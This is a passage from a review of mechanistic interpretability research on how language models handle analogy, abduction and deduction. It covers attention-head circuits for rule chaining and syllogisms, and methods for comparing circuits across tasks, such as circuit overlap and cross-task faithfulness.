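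Lee and colleagues measured how well two stories lined up by counting mutual best matches, which are pairs of words, one from each story, whose internal vectors are more similar to each other than to any other word's vector. For example, "house" in one story might pair with "lungs" in another. When the model chose correctly, the original story had more of these matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, and when it chose wrongly, the distractor usually had more. This pattern resembles the one-to-one mapping that Gentner and other psychologists describe in people. However, Lee and colleagues did not alter the matches to see whether the answers changed, so the mapping could be a by-product of whatever produces the answer.

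### Analogies between facts learned in training

In all these experiments, the analogy was in the prompt. A model might also draw analogies between facts it learned separately during training. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. It defines analogy as a form of induction: if two things share some properties, and one has a further property, the other probably has it too.

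Schaumann's discovery fits this definition. The training data would contain three facts:

- meperidine makes mouse tails curl
- morphine makes mouse tails curl
- morphine is a painkiller

The test is whether the model then completes "meperidine is a" with "painkiller", which was never in the training data.

Xu and colleagues studied a very simple transformer. An attention layer with a value matrix V turns each entity into an internal vector, and a second layer converts that vector into an answer. They train the attention layer first. To predict "curl" for both drugs, training pushes their vectors in the same direction. Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the cosine similarity of the two vectors approaches 1, which means that they point in almost exactly the same direction:

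cos(V·morphine, V·meperidine) ≈ 1

The second layer then learns to output "painkiller" for morphine. It gives the same output for meperidine, which now has nearly the same vector. This mechanism is called feature resemblance, and there is a proof that it solves every test analogy in this setting. The proof requires very long vectors, small starting weights, a low learning rate and many repetitions of the shared properties. In practice, the repetitions were unnecessary, and experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed qualitatively with the theory.

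Whether the analogy works depends on the order of training. It works if the model learns that both drugs curl tails before it learns that morphine is a painkiller. In the reverse order, the model can memorise all three facts without drawing the analogy. This is partly because only the second layer keeps learning in the later phase of this setup, so the two drugs' vectors can no longer move closer together. The effect might be weaker in real models, which usually continue to adjust all their layers.

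Feature resemblance also explains why such analogies can go wrong. Once the vectors for morphine and meperidine are nearly identical, the model will transfer any other property of morphine to meperidine, wrongly including that it comes from poppies. The simplified model has no way to distinguish relevant similarities from irrelevant ones, which is the main difficulty philosophers have found in justifying arguments by analogy.

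The same mechanism can carry out a deduction. Suppose a model is trained on the facts that Tavi is a morp and that morps are fents. Xu and colleagues show that the model can conclude that Tavi is a fent if the training data also include the trivial fact that a morp is a morp. Tavi and "morp" then share a property, so their vectors line up and "fent" transfers from "morp" to Tavi. Xu and colleagues describe this as a special case of analogy, but a logician would call it deduction.

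Feature resemblance also differs from the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues found, though both can solve analogies. Feature resemblance depends on the similarity between two particular entities, while symbol abstraction heads largely ignore which entities are involved. Finding that a model uses one of these mechanisms for some analogies is therefore no reason to expect it to use the same one for others.

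### Abduction

Salimi and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to February 2026, describe the internal mechanisms of abduction as largely unexplored. They list several basic unanswered questions, such as which attention heads are active when a model generates hypotheses and which are active when it evaluates them. Researchers also don't know whether abduction reuses components from deduction and induction or has its own.

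One small exploratory study looked inside models as they solved problems adapted from Sun and Saparov's InAbHyD benchmark. Some problems called for a narrow category, such as "feline" for a tiger, and others for the broader one above it, such as "mammal". A model that worked through the categories should reach the narrower one first, so it should rarely get the broader one right and the narrower one wrong.

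For most of the models tested, accuracy on the two types of problem added up to about 100 per cent. A fixed preference would produce this pattern. A model that names the broader category 70 per cent of the time, regardless of the problem, gets 70 per cent right when that is the answer and 30 per cent right when it isn't. For DeepSeek V3, successes on the broader problems and failures on the narrower ones overlapped by 73 per cent. The study concluded that the models tend to generalise to a fixed level whatever the evidence supports. This would be a response bias, like GPT-4's tendency to avoid answering "neither" in Abe and colleagues' abduction task.

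The search for a mechanism was less successful. A probe could predict something about the answer as early as layer 8, but patching the early layers barely changed the answer. The probe may have picked up information that the model did not use, or the preference may be spread over many components.

The study was an informal first project and identified no circuit. Totals near 100 per cent could also arise by chance, or because one type of problem is harder than the other. Some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable explanations. The problems mixed induction with abduction, and a preference for broad categories could affect both.

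## Mechanisms found in deduction tasks

Researchers have analyzed the internal mechanisms of more models on deduction than on analogy or abduction, partly because logic problems with one right answer are easy to generate. The simplest of these models works through chains of "if... then" rules mainly with induction heads.

### Modus ponens by matching and copying

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each problem listed five rules, such as A>B for "A implies B", and the model had to decide whether a further implication followed from them. It learned to write out the chain of rules before answering 1 for yes or 0 for no. After training on 3,072 problems, it solved 1,024 new ones almost without error.

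In a shortened problem, the rules are A>B and B>C, where ">" means "implies", and the question is whether A>C. A logician would assume A, apply modus ponens with the first rule to get B, and apply it again with the second to get C. The model copies A from the question and then continues one symbol at a time.

| Text written so far | What the second-layer head searches for | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
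| A> | A rule that starts with A | B |
| A>B, | A rule that starts with B | B |
| A>B, B> | A rule that starts with B | C |

The second-layer head is an induction head, except that a ">" separates the two letters it links. The first layer copies the first letter of each rule, such as the A in "A>B", to the position of the rule's last letter. So once the model has written "A>", the second-layer head can match the A and copy the B.

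Maltoni and Ferrara call this step rule completion, and it functions as modus ponens. The middle row of the table shows rule chaining, in which the conclusion of one step becomes the premise of the next. The model reaches its verdict by checking whether the C in the question appears among the conclusions it has written. On 4,096 fresh problems, the second-layer head put an average of 99.2 per cent of its attention on the expected letter during rule completion and 99.8 per cent during rule chaining.

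The circuit does not depend on ">" meaning "implies". If A>B meant that a train runs from A to B, the same weights would find a route. The circuit does respect the direction of a rule, which matters because inferring A from B and "A implies B" would be a fallacy. When the head selects the next rule, it matches a letter only where that letter starts a rule. The model can identify those places by position because every problem has the same layout.

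The circuit also depends on the model writing out the steps. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a larger, six-layer model on up to 150,000 problems to give only the verdict. It memorised the training problems and did little better than guessing on new ones. A small model trained on an earlier version of the data did learn to give the verdict directly, but it had no induction heads. It solved the deductive task without following any rules, by counting the different letters in the prompt, which worked because every problem with the answer "no" contained one extra letter.

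### Working backwards from the goal

An earlier study of a toy model found a different procedure for a similar task. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the links in the tree, and the model has to write the path from the root to a given end point. It found the correct path in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 unseen trees.

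At a fork, the model can't tell which branch to take until it knows which one leads to the goal. It therefore starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer, all before it writes the first step. Brinkmann and colleagues named the attention heads that do the climbing "deduction heads". They resemble induction heads but copy in the opposite direction:

- induction head: A B … A → B
- deduction head: A B … B → A

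To test this account, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant level. If the head only passes on that node, the swap should not hurt performance, and for paths of up to five links the model kept nearly all of its performance. On longer paths the model runs out of layers, so it climbs from several nodes at once, stores the partial paths at positions with no useful content, such as commas, and then joins them. As a fallback, it favours branches that don't end at the next node.

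The name "deduction head" is as misleading as "induction head". If the link from A to B meant "A implies B", the head would infer A from B and the rule, which is abduction in Peirce's scheme. Working backwards can still be part of a sound proof, as long as the search ends at something already known. The trees guarantee this, because every end point connects to the root. Whether the model's procedure counts as deduction depends on the whole search rather than on any one head.

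Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the experiment after removing a bias in how the trees were generated and confirmed the main findings. Their own two-layer model reached only 54 per cent accuracy on the task. When they asked for the same path in reverse, from the end point to the root, the model reached 99.7 per cent with circuits much like those for rule completion. The links were the same in both versions, but only the reverse order allowed a simple circuit.

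### Syllogisms and the repeated term

Both of those models were trained only on their one task. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a deduction circuit in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and counted its answer as correct if it scored C above B, which it did 67 per cent of the time.

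Copying alone gives the wrong answer here. The words "all A are" were followed by B earlier, so heads that copy earlier continuations make B more likely. B would be the correct next symbol in Maltoni and Ferrara's model, which writes out the intermediate step, but GPT-2 has to produce C in one pass.

Kim and colleagues changed the second B to a new letter, so that the premises no longer connected, and used activation patching to find the heads that respond to the connection. They describe four stages:

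1. Copying heads push the model towards B.
2. Induction heads in layers 5 to 7 register that B has occurred twice.
3. A head in layer 11 lowers the score of the repeated letter.
4. Later heads carry information about the letters to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

Ablating these heads steadily lowered performance. Keeping only these heads and replacing the output of all the others with averages fully restored it. The circuit therefore reaches C by eliminating B, and none of the four stages follows the link from A through B to C. Kim and colleagues call this error correction and note that human experts would apply a rule of inference instead.

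They then tried the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever the terms refer to. It was sufficient for the five affirmative forms, built from "all" and "some", but for none of the ten that contain "no" or "not". GPT-2's accuracy on those ten ranged from only 4 to 59 per cent, so it may have had no good mechanism for them. Even so, a circuit that covers a third of the valid forms is hardly a general mechanism for deduction. Three somewhat larger models from the Pythia and Llama families showed a compatible pattern. The Qwen models they tested also suppressed the repeated term, but at a different position.

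Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, doubt that such results are about reasoning. They point to a well-known circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". The circuit finds the names, suppresses the repeated one and outputs the other. In their view, a base model, which is trained only to continue text, can produce valid conclusions as accidental by-products of patterns like this. A base model also has no particular reason to give correct answers. It may follow a question with a wrong answer, as textbooks sometimes do before explaining the mistake.

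This objection has some merit for the syllogism task. "All A are B" is one of the premises, so it also follows from them, and a model that prefers B has not made a logical mistake. But we can't tell which mechanism a model learned just from what it was trained to do. If the circuit responded to validity, it would be a mechanism for deduction even if it had developed by accident. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms, all of them valid, and invalid arguments would be a better test. Given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", a procedure that just drops the repeated term would answer C, which doesn't follow.

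### How far content affects the syllogism circuit

A deductively valid argument stays valid whatever its terms refer to, so a purely logical circuit should work equally well on letters, true statements and false ones. Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words, making some arguments believable ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and others unbelievable ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). The circuit was necessary for both types. On its own, it restored most of the performance on believable arguments but not on unbelievable ones, so other heads must contribute to the unbelievable ones.

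They also replaced the subject of the argument, which shouldn't affect the choice between B and C. The gap between the two scores stayed the same on average with letters but shrank by 0.66 with words. The effect with words varied a lot between arguments (standard deviation 1.27). The model was evidently using what it knew about pilots or men as well as the form of the argument.

Much larger models have the same weakness when they answer directly. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models to judge whether syllogisms were valid. The accuracies below are for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 90 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium.

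| Argument | Written reasoning | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | No | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | No | 68% | 98% |
| Valid | Yes | 99% | 93% |
| Invalid | Yes | 87% | 100% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the effect of content as the gain in accuracy when plausibility favors the correct verdict, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. The gain was 35 percentage points without written reasoning and about 10 with it. For the newer Qwen3-14B, it was 21 points without written reasoning and 1 point with it. Content therefore interferes mostly when a model judges an argument without writing out its reasoning.

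### Propositional problems in larger models

Propositional logic deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "implies". In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied it in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. One of their problems has two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". Given that A and D are true and B is false, the model has to work out whether C is true.

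After seeing worked examples, the models answered with a short proof that begins "A is true". Hong and colleagues examined how the models choose the first letter, A. To choose it, a model has to find the rule about C, ignore the one about E, and pick the fact that determines the answer. On problems with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs 83 per cent of the time and Mistral 70 per cent. The 27B model, which also had to handle "and", scored 86 per cent.

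The researchers found four families of attention heads by patching in values from a prompt that asked about E instead of C. Rule-locating heads find the rule the question is about, and mover heads bring this information to the end of the prompt. Fact-processing heads then attend to the relevant facts, and decision heads attend to the letter the model will write.

In Gemma-2-9B, the circuit has 13 heads. Hong and colleagues let only these heads vary with the real question and fixed all the others at their values from the altered prompt. The gap between the scores of the right and wrong letters was still 94 per cent of its normal size. When they removed any one family of heads from the circuit, at most 17 per cent of the gap remained. The two prompts differed only in the question, so these results apply only to how the model uses the question. Other heads could still be needed to process the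 rules and facts.

Locating a rule and moving information are general retrieval, but choosing which fact to cite also depends on whether the rule uses "and" or "or". Suppose A is true and B is false. If the rule is "A or B implies C", the fact to cite is that A is true. If the rule is "A and B implies C", the fact to cite is that B is false, because the rule then fails to establish C. Gemma-2-27B has attention heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and patching them had a strong effect when the researchers swapped one word for the other. Of all the components in these studies, those heads look the most like parts of a logical mechanism. But the experiments covered only this type of problem, so the heads might respond to "and" and "or" in any text.

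It is unclear how well findings from toy models carry over to models like these. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that language models given arguments such as "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal" tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains irrelevant premises. A three-layer transformer trained on the task also guessed for a long time, then abruptly reached 100 per cent accuracy. Guo and colleagues think the mechanism they found in it generalises to larger models. Hong and colleagues were less optimistic. The three-layer models they trained on their own problems were nearly perfect, but mixed the steps together and had computed part of the answer by the second layer. The language models did little until they reached the question, and then used separate heads for separate steps.

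Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, covered a wider range of logic, with 11 types of rule and problems of one or two steps. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen3 models, all of which had to answer immediately. In a typical prompt, A is true, B is false, and C is defined as "not A or not B", so C is true.

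They replaced each part of the prompt with averages, layer by layer, to see when it mattered. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the layout of the prompt. They sorted the attention heads into three roles:

- Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between clauses.
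- Transmission heads gather the content of a clause at its last word.
- Fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, look back at the words "True" and "False".

Chen and colleagues ablated 64 heads at a time in Qwen3-14B, all with the same role, and measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. This margin fell by 0.74 for fact-retrieval heads, 0.72 for transmission heads and 0.39 for splitting heads. It rose by 0.04 when they ablated random heads with none of these roles. The evidence was weaker in the other model families, as the roles did not separate cleanly in Llama and even random ablations badly impaired Mistral. The analysis also included only problems that a model got right in both the original and an altered version, about 75 per cent of problems for Qwen3 but only 35 to 40 per cent for Llama and Mistral.

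None of the three roles includes evaluating "not A or not B". If A and B are both true, the right answer is "False". That word doesn't appear in the facts, so the model can't copy it from them, and some component has to compute it. Chen and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers matter at each stage, but did not determine what those layers compute. In Hong and colleagues' problems, by contrast, most feed-forward layers had little effect, perhaps because the answer was always a letter from the prompt.

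### Choosing premises and rules in a written proof

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) extended this kind of analysis to multi-step proofs. They used five models from the Qwen3, Llama and phi families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Worked examples in the prompt taught the models to list the known facts, pick one or more as premises, name a rule and write down the new fact. For example, if O is known and Rule 2 is "If O then U", the model picks O, applies Rule 2 and adds U to the list.

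In each step, the models were least confident when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that called for different choices and patched the attention heads one at a time. Patching the 30 most influential heads together, about 3 per cent of the total in Llama-3.1-8B, restored nearly all of the original preference when the models were choosing premises and rules, and 60 to 85 per cent when they were deciding whether to add another premise. Many more heads were involved in reading facts and rules from the prompt, and these were in earlier layers.

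To test whether the models need these heads, the researchers set the heads' output to zero and gave the models two standard sets of logic problems, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Guessing would score 50 per cent on ProntoQA and 33 per cent on ProofWriter. The table shows the models' accuracy without the heads for choosing rules (about 1 per cent of all heads) and without the heads for all three decisions (about 3 per cent). Each group includes some of the heads that read the relevant information.

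| Model | ProntoQA, rule heads removed | ProntoQA, all three removed | ProofWriter, rule heads removed | ProofWriter, all three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 0.0% | 35.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.6% | 0.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| phi-4 | 26.2% | 35.0% | 47.5% | 41.0% |

These losses were large. Removing 3 per cent of heads at random had little effect, and removing random heads from the same layers did much less damage than removing the selected ones.

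A model that reasoned badly but still answered should get about half of the ProntoQA problems right, so the scores near zero need explaining. Llama kept writing steps until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. The Qwen models often departed from the required format. The output of phi-4 is more informative because it kept to the format more than 99 per cent of the time. In one problem, it started from the fact that Rex was a jompus, applied a rule about numpuses and concluded that Rex was a numpus. It then added this false conclusion to its list of facts, as the format required. It still followed the steps of a proof but no longer matched rules to premises.

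Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing the heads for a single decision had little effect on the scores of Qwen3-8B and phi-4 but lowered those of Llama and Qwen3-4B more. Removing all three groups lowered MMLU scores further, though far less than it lowered logic scores. The researchers conclude that the heads are particularly important for deduction but not exclusive to it.

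The smaller loss on MMLU is weak evidence that the heads are specialised for logic. If removing them made a model fail one lookup in ten on any subject, it would still get 90 per cent of single-lookup questions right, but only 35 per cent of proofs that need ten lookups (0.9¹⁰). General damage to retrieval would therefore show up mainly in long proofs. In one example with ordinary wording, phi-4 seemed to lose the ability to read the facts in the prompt, which fits this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that setting outputs to zero can disrupt a model in unnatural ways. A fairer comparison would use a task of similar length and format that requires no deduction, such as following a long series of analogies.

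### One deductive mechanism or several

The table lists the operations each study reports. The last column gives any that go beyond finding information in the prompt and copying or moving it.

| Study | Retrieval and copying | Other operations |
|---|---|---|
| Maltoni and Ferrara | Find the rule that starts with the current letter, copy its conclusion, find the next rule | Check whether the goal has been reached |
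| Brinkmann and colleagues | Find the link that ends at the current node, copy its start, repeat | Join partial paths, avoid dead ends |
| Kim and colleagues | Detect a repeated term, carry the terms to the end | Suppress the repeated term |
| Hong and colleagues | Locate the rule, move it to the end, copy the chosen letter | Select the fact that settles the question, distinguish "and" from "or" |
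| Chen and colleagues | Gather each clause at its last word, fetch truth values | Mark the boundaries of clauses, evaluate the expression (not traced) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Read facts and rules from the prompt | Match a rule's conditions to known facts, choose a premise and a rule, decide when to stop |

In coarse terms, most of these models find the relevant statement, move it to where it is used and select an answer. This description treats deduction as a single mechanism, but it is so broad that it would also cover many tasks that aren't deduction, such as looking up a phone number in a list.

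At a finer level, the models use different procedures even for problems with nearly the same logical form. To get from A to C by way of B, Maltoni and Ferrara's model follows rules forwards, Brinkmann and colleagues' model works backwards, and GPT-2 eliminates B. The logical form of a problem therefore doesn't determine the algorithm. But the three models also differ in size, training and answer format, so the comparison can't show that a single model uses several algorithms for deduction.

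The evidence for a common mechanism is better within narrower groups of tasks. Hong and colleagues found the same four families of heads in three language models. The heads that Nguyen and colleagues identified using artificial problems also mattered on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, and across three styles of written proof, although all three followed the same sequence of steps. These results support a shared procedure for applying explicitly stated rules, but they don't extend to syllogisms with "no" or to deductions about which of two people is taller.

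The last two studies in the table both examined Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so researchers could test whether the heads that retrieve truth values for a direct answer also select premises in a written proof. If so, the next question is whether those heads do the same job in problems without deduction.

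## Comparing circuits between kinds of task

Researchers have to compare mechanisms across tasks to learn whether the attention heads that choose premises in a proof also help with analogies. Nguyen and colleagues made a rough comparison when they ablated their deduction heads and found that performance fell less on general knowledge questions than on deduction. A fuller approach is to find a separate circuit for each task and measure how similar the circuits are. Researchers have done this for grammar, arithmetic and factual recall, and their results suggest what a comparison of deduction, induction, abduction and analogy would need.

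### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

These studies often describe a circuit as a set of connections, each of which carries the output of one component to a later one. The simplest measure of similarity counts the connections that two circuits share:

circuit overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

Suppose a model has 30,000 connections, and the circuits for a deduction task and an analogy task contain 1,500 each. If both circuits were chosen at random, they would share about 75 connections, because each contains 5 per cent of the model. If they share 300, that is four times as many as expected by chance, but only 11 per cent of the 2,700 different connections in the two circuits combined. A researcher could cite this overlap as evidence of either a shared mechanism or separate ones, depending on which figure they used.

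Two circuits can easily share more connections than chance predicts. The number shared by random circuits of this size has a standard deviation of about 8, so even 100 shared connections, an overlap of 3 per cent, would be statistically significant. Real circuits are also not random, since each has to link the prompt to the answer, and unrelated tasks may use some of the same connections to do so.

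A better baseline is the overlap between two tasks of the same kind. If a deduction task and an analogy task share 300 connections, while two deduction tasks share 900, an overlap of 43 per cent, the gap suggests a real difference between the two kinds. If the two deduction tasks share only 310, the kind of reasoning makes almost no difference to the overlap.

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. To test a deduction circuit on an analogy, researchers run the model on the analogy but let only the connections in the deduction circuit carry their normal values. All the other connections carry values from an altered prompt that has a different answer. The researchers then compare the model's preference for the right answer in three conditions:

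faithfulness = (circuit − altered prompt) / (whole model − altered prompt)

For example, the right answer might score 5 points above the wrong one in the whole model, 3 points below it on the altered prompt, and 1 point above it with the deduction circuit. The faithfulness is then (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the altered prompt.

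Overlap and faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. If a few shared connections account for most of the performance on both tasks, faithfulness can be high even when overlap is low. Two circuits can also share 90 per cent of their connections and still fail at each other's tasks, if each lacks one connection that the other task needs. Circuit size also affects faithfulness, because a large circuit is more likely to contain the connections another task needs. A circuit can score above 1 on faithfulness if it omits components that push towards the wrong answer.

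### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle's *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) applied both measures to a distinction from neuroscience. Many neuroscientists think the human brain has a network that handles grammar and word meaning but not reasoning or arithmetic. A related distinction separates formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to do things such as reason or recall facts). Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using ten main tasks.

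| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| Make a verb agree with its subject | Work out who received an object |
| Choose "he" or "she" | Track which object is in which box |
| Choose "never" or "ever" | Find an object's colour in the prompt |
| Name a category, such as "flower" for roses | Complete a year so that it is later than another |
| Form the plural of an invented word | Name a country's capital |

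They also included the reverse of the last task, naming a country from its capital. For each task they used 500 prompts and looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. Average circuit size ranged from 0.7 per cent of the model's connections for verb agreement to 3 per cent for colours. Because of this difference in size, the verb and colour circuits would overlap by only about 24 per cent even if the verb circuit lay entirely inside the colour circuit.

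| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance, but formal tasks overlapped with each other only slightly more than with functional ones. Tasks with narrower similarities overlapped more. The two tasks about capitals had an overlap of 0.43, and the tasks about recipients, boxes and colours, which all involve keeping track of a described situation, averaged 0.27.

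Every circuit contained every feed-forward layer, and most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between these layers. Removing this shared backbone cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the backbone does not account for all the overlap.

The faithfulness scores fit the formal-functional distinction better. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks formed one cluster, separate from all the functional tasks. The separation was clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or single neurons. They argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the most important connections. But the median of 0.11 is still low, since it means a typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the model's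 performance on another formal task, compared with at least 85 per cent on its own.

If a study found little overlap between the circuits for deduction and analogy, that would not be enough to conclude that they have separate mechanisms, because two deduction tasks might overlap just as little. In Llama-3 8B, the circuits for simple arithmetic and for choosing a later year did not overlap especially heavily, although both tasks count as formal reasoning. A study that measured only overlap could also miss a category that appears in the faithfulness scores.

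### When circuits are not specific to their tasks

Overlap also depends on how researchers build the circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models. The circuits were made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the average overlap between different tasks was 0.56. This figure is not comparable with Hanna and colleagues' 0.11, because the two studies used different units and selected them differently.

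Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. If ablating a "deduction circuit" of this kind made deduction fail, ablating an addition circuit might therefore have done the same. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29 points. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next, so these circuits do little to explain how a model handles the task in general.

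Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components unique to the addition circuit, accuracy on addition fell by 95 per cent and accuracy on the other tasks by 25 per cent, so their method of comparing circuits can detect specialised components.

The circuits also depended on the technique used to find them. Circuits found for the same task with two techniques overlapped by only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between circuits found for different tasks with one technique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome (2026)* questions the more basic assumption that each behaviour has one privileged circuit. A comparison of deduction and analogy must at least use the same technique, units and cutoff for both.

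### Arithmetic in two formats and with two instructions

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026), Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano tested whether circuits depend on the format of a problem or on what the model has to do with it. They gave five models ten tasks. In one, the model calculated expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3. In another, it did the same calculations written in words, and in a third, it spelled out the expression without calculating it. Other tasks tested grammar and vocabulary.

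The table shows cross-task faithfulness in Qwen3-8B, with circuits that contain the top 2.5 per cent of connections.

| Circuit found on | Calculation in digits | Calculation in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

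The circuits for calculations in digits and in words were nearly interchangeable, so the change of format made little difference. On calculations in words, the circuit for digits scored 0.53, and the circuit found on those problems scored 0.57. The two circuits also had a relatively high overlap.

The effect of the instruction is less clear. The circuit for calculation in digits scored only 0.40 on spelling out, compared with 0.98 for the spelling circuit, even though both tasks used the same expressions. But the spelling circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, 80 per cent of the calculation circuit's own score. Kisako and colleagues suspect that fixing the circuit size left unnecessary connections in the spelling circuit, because such transfer weakened when they used the smallest circuits that recovered 85 per cent of performance. Their main experiments also scored only the first token of each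 answer, so a model only had to convert "2" to "two" to be scored correct on spelling out 2 * 1 + 3.

The calculation circuits were useless for verb agreement, but the verb circuit scored 0.24 on calculation. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits. This seems fair for these tasks, though the separation is weaker when the verb circuit is applied to calculation.

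They also tested a more abstract similarity. Some linguists think grammar and arithmetic share a nested structure, so the researchers gave the models a parsing task in each. For arithmetic, the model had to identify which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. For language, it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase in sentences such as "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the language parsing circuit scored only 0.18 on arithmetic parsing, and the arithmetic parsing circuit scored 0.14 on language parsing.

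The circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and word categories scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on parsing arithmetic, despite having no obvious connection to it. Most of these scores fell when Kisako and colleagues evaluated the whole answer instead of its first token. A cross-task faithfulness of 0.3 between deduction and analogy could therefore mean very little unless unrelated circuits score lower.

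"Deduction" is an abstract description of a task, like "parsing", and two tasks that fit the description may not share a circuit. Researchers could test this by adapting both of Kisako and colleagues' controls. To control for format, they could write the same deductions in words and in symbols. To control for the instruction, they could use Abe and colleagues' syllogisms, which pair the same premises with both tasks. Format may still matter for reasoning, despite the arithmetic result. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the heads for letter analogies resembled those for abstract rules more than those for word analogies.

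### Sorting heads by human cognitive functions

Another approach starts with a list of human abilities and looks for the attention heads behind each one. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses eight: retrieving information from the prompt, recalling knowledge, understanding meaning, understanding grammar, calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. The list omits induction, abduction and analogy. Logical reasoning and inference are hard to tell apart, since the labelling instructions define both as drawing conclusions by following rules of logic.

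The CogQA dataset started with 750 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o broke each one into simpler questions, each labeled with one cognitive function. For a question about a discounted newspaper subscription, finding the normal price in the text counts as retrieval, and working out the discount counts as calculation. Human annotators corrected labels and removed poor breakdowns, which left 570 main questions and 3,402 simpler ones.

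Ma and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the label from the outputs of a model's attention heads as it answered. Across six models, the classifier was right 75 to 85 per cent of the time. They ranked the heads by how much each contributed to predicting each label and selected the highest-ranked ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected 6 per cent of heads for calculation and 14 per cent for logical reasoning.

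Suppressing the selected heads usually did far more damage than suppressing the same number of random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing random heads left 85 per cent of retrieval answers much the same, while suppressing the retrieval heads left only 8 per cent much the same. One exception was Qwen3-8B, where suppressing the logical reasoning heads did no more damage to logical reasoning than suppressing random heads.

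These comparisons show that the selected heads matter, but not that they matter more for one function than for another. To test whether they do, Ma and colleagues suppressed the retrieval heads and the recall heads in turn and tested both functions each time. The table gives the share of answers that stayed much the same.

| Model | Heads suppressed | Retrieval | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 85% | 84% |
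| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71% | 30% |

The result for Qwen3-8B is a double dissociation, but in Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads damaged recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads did. A second measure of how much the answers changed reversed that order, but the retrieval heads clearly mattered for both retrieval and recall.

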